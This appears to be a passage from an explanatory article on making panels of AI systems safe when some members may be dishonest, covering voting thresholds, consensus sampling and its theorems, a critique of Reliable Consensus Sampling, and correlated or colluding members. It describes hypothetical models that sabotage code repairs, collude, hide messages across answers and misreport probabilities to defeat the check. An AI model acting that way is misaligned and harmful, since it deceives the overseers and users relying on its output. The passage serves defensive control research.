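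The last two columns always add up to *n* + 1, so requiring an extra vote makes it harder to force a false answer and easier to force an abstention. The same problem arises when a group of servers must agree on a record even though some of them may fail or lie. Computer scientists call a server Byzantine if it may behave in any way. *Flexible Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2019) describes the choice of how many servers must agree as a trade-off between safety (never settling on conflicting records) and liveness (continuing to reach decisions).

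(A famous result about such groups requires more than two thirds of the members to be honest. There the members have to reach agreement by sending one another messages, and a liar can tell each of them something different. An overseer who collects the votes herself needs only an honest majority.)

For the hospital's software repairs, where a false approval is far worse than a review, the overseer might require four votes out of five. Two dishonest systems could then send every repair to the programmer, but it would take four to get a faulty repair installed. Honest mistakes lower both numbers. If one honest system wrongly approves a faulty repair, three colluders are enough to get it installed, and if one wrongly rejects a sound repair, a single dishonest system can force an abstention.

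A strict rule also makes a panel abstain more often when every system is honest. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports results for a panel of four models from different families. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, requiring all four to agree instead of three lowered the share of questions answered from 71.8% to 53.4% and raised accuracy from 88.8% to 92.5%. On two difficult exams, even the unanimous answers were right only 77% of the time (GPQA) and 70% of the time (MMLU-Pro).

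Some panels give more weight to systems that report high confidence, which lets a dishonest system increase the weight of its vote. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) tested such a method in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, using seven agents, one of which gave wrong answers and reported complete confidence. When all the agents could read each other's answers, average accuracy on 30 commonsense questions fell from 69.0% to 14.3%. In the paper's own method, each agent scores the others' answers, discards up to three of the lowest-scoring ones, but only if they score below its own, and then revises its answer. With this method, accuracy stayed at 69.5%.

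Dishonest members can also have more influence than their votes give them if the systems talk to one another. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026), eight honest agents tried to settle on one of the numbers they had started with, in a group that also included one to four dishonest agents. The game ended when two thirds of all agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The eight honest agents had enough votes to stop even when there were four dishonest ones, but most failures were timeouts, so the dishonest agents must have kept the others from settling on a number.

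The dishonest agents rarely brought about agreement on an invalid number, but this is weak evidence that they couldn't have, since their instructions told them to prevent agreement. A timeout isn't good evidence of dishonesty either. With no dishonest agents, the larger of the two models tested reached valid agreement in only 67.4% of runs and the smaller in 15.8%. Warning the larger model that dishonest agents might be present lowered its rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Each setting had 25 runs, and both models were small, so stronger ones may agree more easily. An overseer can avoid having to interpret timeouts by counting the sealed first answers.

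### Consensus sampling

Counting votes works when two honest systems can give the same answer. If the hospital asks three systems to write a repair, they will write three different programs, and a dishonest system may hide a weakness that no reviewer can find by reading the code. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) instead compares how likely each system was to produce a given output. It adapts an idea from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023), which combines models trained on separate data so that the result rarely reproduces a work that was in only one model's training data.

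Let *n* be the number of models and *s* the number that the designer assumes are safe. She doesn't need to know which ones are safe.

1. Pick a model at random and have it write an answer.
2. Work out the probability with which each of the *n* models would have written exactly that answer.
3. Take the average of the *s* lowest probabilities and divide it by the average of all *n*. Accept the answer with the resulting probability.
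4. If the procedure rejects the answer, start again with a new draw, up to *R* rounds in total.
5. If it has accepted nothing after *R* rounds, abstain.

Suppose two of three models are safe. One model writes a repair to which the three give probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The two lowest average 0.35 and all three average 0.4, so the procedure accepts the repair with a probability of 0.35/0.4, or about 88%. The dishonest model then writes a sabotaged repair, to which it gives a probability of 0.9 and the other two give 0.001 each. The two lowest average 0.001 and all three average about 0.3, so the procedure accepts this repair with a probability of 0.001/0.3, or about once in 300 times.

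The first theorem concerns risk, meaning the probability of delivering an output from some set of unsafe ones. The risk is at most

*R* × the average risk of the *s* safest models.

The bound follows from multiplying the probability of drawing a particular answer by the probability of accepting it. The average over all *n* models cancels, so the probability that a round returns the answer is the average of the *s* lowest probabilities the models give it. This is at most the average over the *s* safe models, whatever the others do. Each round therefore adds at most the safe models' average risk, and there are at most *R* rounds. The designer doesn't have to define "unsafe", because the argument works for any set of outputs.

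The second theorem limits how often the procedure abstains, but it also requires that more than half of the models be safe and that their outputs overlap. The overlap of two models is the sum, over every possible answer, of the lower of their two probabilities. It is 1 if the models are identical and 0 if they never give the same answer.

A dishonest model can give every honest answer a probability of zero, which pulls down the average of the *s* lowest. But if most models are safe, there are fewer than *s* dishonest ones, so at least one of the *s* lowest probabilities belongs to a safe model. Let *Z* be the chance that a round accepts an answer. If the safe models overlap by Δ, then *Z* is at least Δ/*s*, and the procedure abstains with a probability of at most

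(1 − Δ/*s*)^*R*.

With three models, two of them safe, and an overlap of 0.2, this is 0.9^*R*. Suppose each safe model produces an unsafe output one time in a million.

| Rounds allowed | Abstention, at most | Risk per million, at most, from the first theorem | Risk per million, at most, if the overlap is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 59% | 5 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 35% | 10 | 6.5 |
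| 22 | 10% | 22 | 9.0 |
| 44 | 1% | 44 | 9.9 |

The bound in the third column rises in proportion to *R*, so reducing abstention from 35% to 10% more than doubles it. The last column follows from the same proof. Later rounds happen only if all earlier ones fail, so they add less and less risk, and the total never exceeds 1/*Z* times the safe models' average. An overseer rarely knows the overlap in advance, which is why the first theorem doesn't depend on it.

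The choice of *s* works like a voting threshold, because an answer can be accepted only if at least *n* − *s* + 1 models give it some probability. With three models, that means two of them if *s* = 2 and all of them if *s* = 1. With *s* = 1, the bound on risk holds even if only one model is safe, but a single dishonest model can force an abstention by giving the others' answers a probability of zero. A panel of two models is as vulnerable here as it is in a vote, because a safe majority of two requires both models to be safe.

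The method also discards a brilliant answer if only one model finds it. Kalai and colleagues accept this loss because that model could be the dishonest one.

The guarantee requires the true probabilities, and a dishonest model has a strong reason to misstate them. Suppose it always writes the sabotaged repair but reports a probability of 0.001 for it, the same as the honest models. All three figures are then equal, so the procedure accepts the sabotaged repair whenever it is drawn, which happens a third of the time in the first round. The overseer therefore has to draw the answers and compute the probabilities directly from the models. If she can see only what a company's service reports about its model, she has to trust the company too.

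### What the models have to share

Kalai and colleagues tested the procedure on images that hide a message. They used the image model Janus-Pro-7B for all three sources. Two sources drew ordinary pictures from 30 prompts, such as a lighthouse in a storm, and the third drew pictures that encoded a made-up 20-digit credit card number. The third source's pictures looked normal, but a decoder recovered the number from all 150 of them.

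Choosing a source at random would have returned a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and none with four. The test used only 30 prompts, so the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 12%.

The test was also easy. The two honest sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. With complete overlap, the formula above predicts abstention on at most half of the prompts after one round and 6% after four. The third source was simple to detect because it gave its own picture a probability of one and every other picture zero. Kalai and colleagues present the experiment as a check that the method works as expected, and the results do show this.

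Two honest language models writing long texts may overlap very little. Suppose they differ only in punctuation, and at each of 100 places one uses a comma 60% of the time and the other 40%. Their overlap is 80% at each place but only about 4% over the whole text. The procedure might then need more than 100 rounds to bring abstention down to 10%. Real models may overlap somewhat more, since a model continuing a text tends to match its existing style. But Kalai and colleagues call low overlap a crucial limitation and leave most of the work on increasing it to others.

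One of their suggestions is to have the large models write short hints for a small, trusted model, which then writes the answer. Another is to ask for constrained answers. Two answers to a yes/no question overlap only if they agree. An overseer who wants to know the notice period in a contract should therefore ask for the number of days rather than a paragraph about it.

An abstention on a long text is therefore weak evidence that any model is dishonest. The overseer also has to be careful about what she sends to human review. If the danger is a flaw nobody can find by reading, a programmer who receives the rejected repairs and picks the one that looks best may install sabotaged code. The theorem covers only answers the procedure accepted. The programmer should start from the original fault report, or test the repair in a setting where hidden code can do no damage.

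Dishonest models can also spread a hidden message across several answers. Kalai and colleagues show that they can pass at most log₂(*R* + 1) bits through each answer, beyond what the safe models would reveal anyway. At *R* = 22 that is about 4.5 bits. The card numbers in the experiment took 67 bits, so a dishonest model would need at least 15 answers to reveal one, which is not many for a system in daily use.

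### A method that never abstains

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that consensus sampling abstains too often to be useful, since someone who asks for a diagnosis or a calculation needs an answer. The paper proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which runs the same *R* rounds but keeps every rejected answer. If no round accepts an answer, it shortlists the rejected answers that came closest to acceptance, up to *s* of them. For each, it adds up the *n* − *s* highest probabilities the models gave it, and it delivers the answer with the largest sum.

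But *n* − *s* is also the number of models that may be dishonest, so an answer can win this last step with support from dishonest models alone. Suppose again that two of three models are safe. Each safe model chooses with equal probability among ten repairs, none of which the other safe model ever writes, and the dishonest model always writes the same sabotaged repair. No repair has support from more than one model, so consensus sampling always abstains.

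With two rounds, Reliable Consensus Sampling shortlists both rejected repairs. The sabotaged one has a top probability of 1 and any honest one has 0.1, so the sabotaged repair wins if it came up at all. The chance of that is

1 − (2/3)² = 5/9,

or 56%. Picking one model at random and using its answer would have delivered the sabotaged repair only 33% of the time.

No change to the last step could fully solve this. When three models write three unrelated answers, the one the procedure delivers may come from the dishonest model. More generally, Kalai and colleagues prove that for any rule that always answers, some choice of which *s* models are safe makes the rule's worst-case risk at least 1/*Z* times theirs. If *Z* is zero, no bound of this kind holds for such a rule.

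*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* nevertheless claims that the risk is at most *n* times the safe models' average, plus a negligible amount. Its proof first shows that the risk is at most

*R* × ε + (1 − *Z*)^*R* × ρ,

where ε is the safe models' average risk and ρ is the chance that the last step delivers something unsafe. The first term is within the claimed limit if *R* is no larger than *n*. The second is negligible only if *R* is large.

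A panel of three models allows three rounds. If *Z* is 0.1, as it could be in the table above, all three rounds fail 73% of the time, so the second term may be as large as 73%. Even with two identical safe models, as in the image experiment, it could be 12.5%. At *Z* = 0.1, reducing the chance of reaching the last step to one in a million takes 132 rounds, and so at least 132 models. The paper lets the number of models grow with the number of rounds, so both conditions can hold for very large panels if *Z* doesn't shrink as models join, but the claimed guarantee fails for three or five models.

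The paper also reports 8,000 simulated runs per setting, with answer probabilities based on three Qwen models and, for the dishonest members, altered versions of them. It measures the share of cases in which a safe model wrote the delivered answer, so every abstention lowers consensus sampling's score. Subtraction gives the share from unsafe models.

| Setting | Method | From safe models | From unsafe models | Abstained |
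|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe majority | Consensus sampling | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| Safe majority | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Half of the models unsafe | Consensus sampling | 15.8% | 11.7% | 72.5% |
| Half of the models unsafe | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 81.5% | 18.5% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Consensus sampling | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
| Unsafe models collude | Reliable Consensus Sampling | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

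With a safe majority or with collusion, the new method delivered answers from unsafe models about twice as often as consensus sampling did. But unsafe models wrote a smaller share of the answers it delivered. When they colluded, that share was 32%, compared with 91% of the few answers that consensus sampling delivered. The 91% may make consensus sampling look worse than it is, because an unsafe model can write a harmless answer, and consensus sampling favours answers that safe models would also have written.

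The objection about abstention is still fair, because few overseers have the staff to review 72% of cases. If nobody can review them and any answer is better than none, as when choosing a title for a report, the new method is a reasonable choice. But for the hospital's repairs, rejecting any repair the panel can't agree on is safer than installing the one whose backers support it most strongly.

### Whether the members are separate

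All these rules count dishonest members, which assumes that each member's dishonesty is independent of the others'. Suppose each system has a 5% chance of being dishonest. If those chances are independent, a panel of three has about a 0.7% chance of having at least two dishonest members, and a panel of five has about a 0.1% chance of having at least three. But if all the systems run on the same model, and that model has a 5% chance of being dishonest, then the whole panel has a 5% chance of being dishonest, whatever its size. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI agents, warns that tampering with one company's model could compromise every agent that uses it, including those that check the others.

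The designer should therefore count developers as well as systems. Suppose two companies supply two systems each, a third supplies one, and an answer needs three votes. No company can force an answer or an abstention alone. If an answer needs four votes, either company with two systems can force an abstention. Under the three-vote rule, a company that supplies three of the five systems can force either outcome.

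Adding members can also make it easier for dishonest systems to force an abstention. If a fourth independent system joins and three votes are now required, the chance that dishonest members can force an answer falls from 0.7% to about 0.05%, but the chance that they can force an abstention doubles to 1.4%. *Real Life Is Uncertain. Consensus Should Be Too!* (2026) finds a similar effect among servers, where a larger group tolerates more failures but also has more members that can fail.

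The number of dishonest members may also change. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that the standard theory assumes this number is fixed and known, but one corrupted agent can pass on text that corrupts others. An attacker does not always need a dishonest member, either. Kalai and colleagues note that some jailbreaks (inputs that make a model ignore its safety training) work on many models. A supplier could hide one in a contract and mislead every system that reads it.

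Separate systems may also find a way to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. An overseer can test for such contact by putting a different harmless detail, such as an invented reference number, in each system's copy of the documents. If one system's number turns up in another's answer or working notes, the two are not separate, and she should count them as one panel member until she has found the leak. Finding no shared numbers is weaker evidence that the systems are separate, because systems that coordinate on purpose could leave the numbers out.
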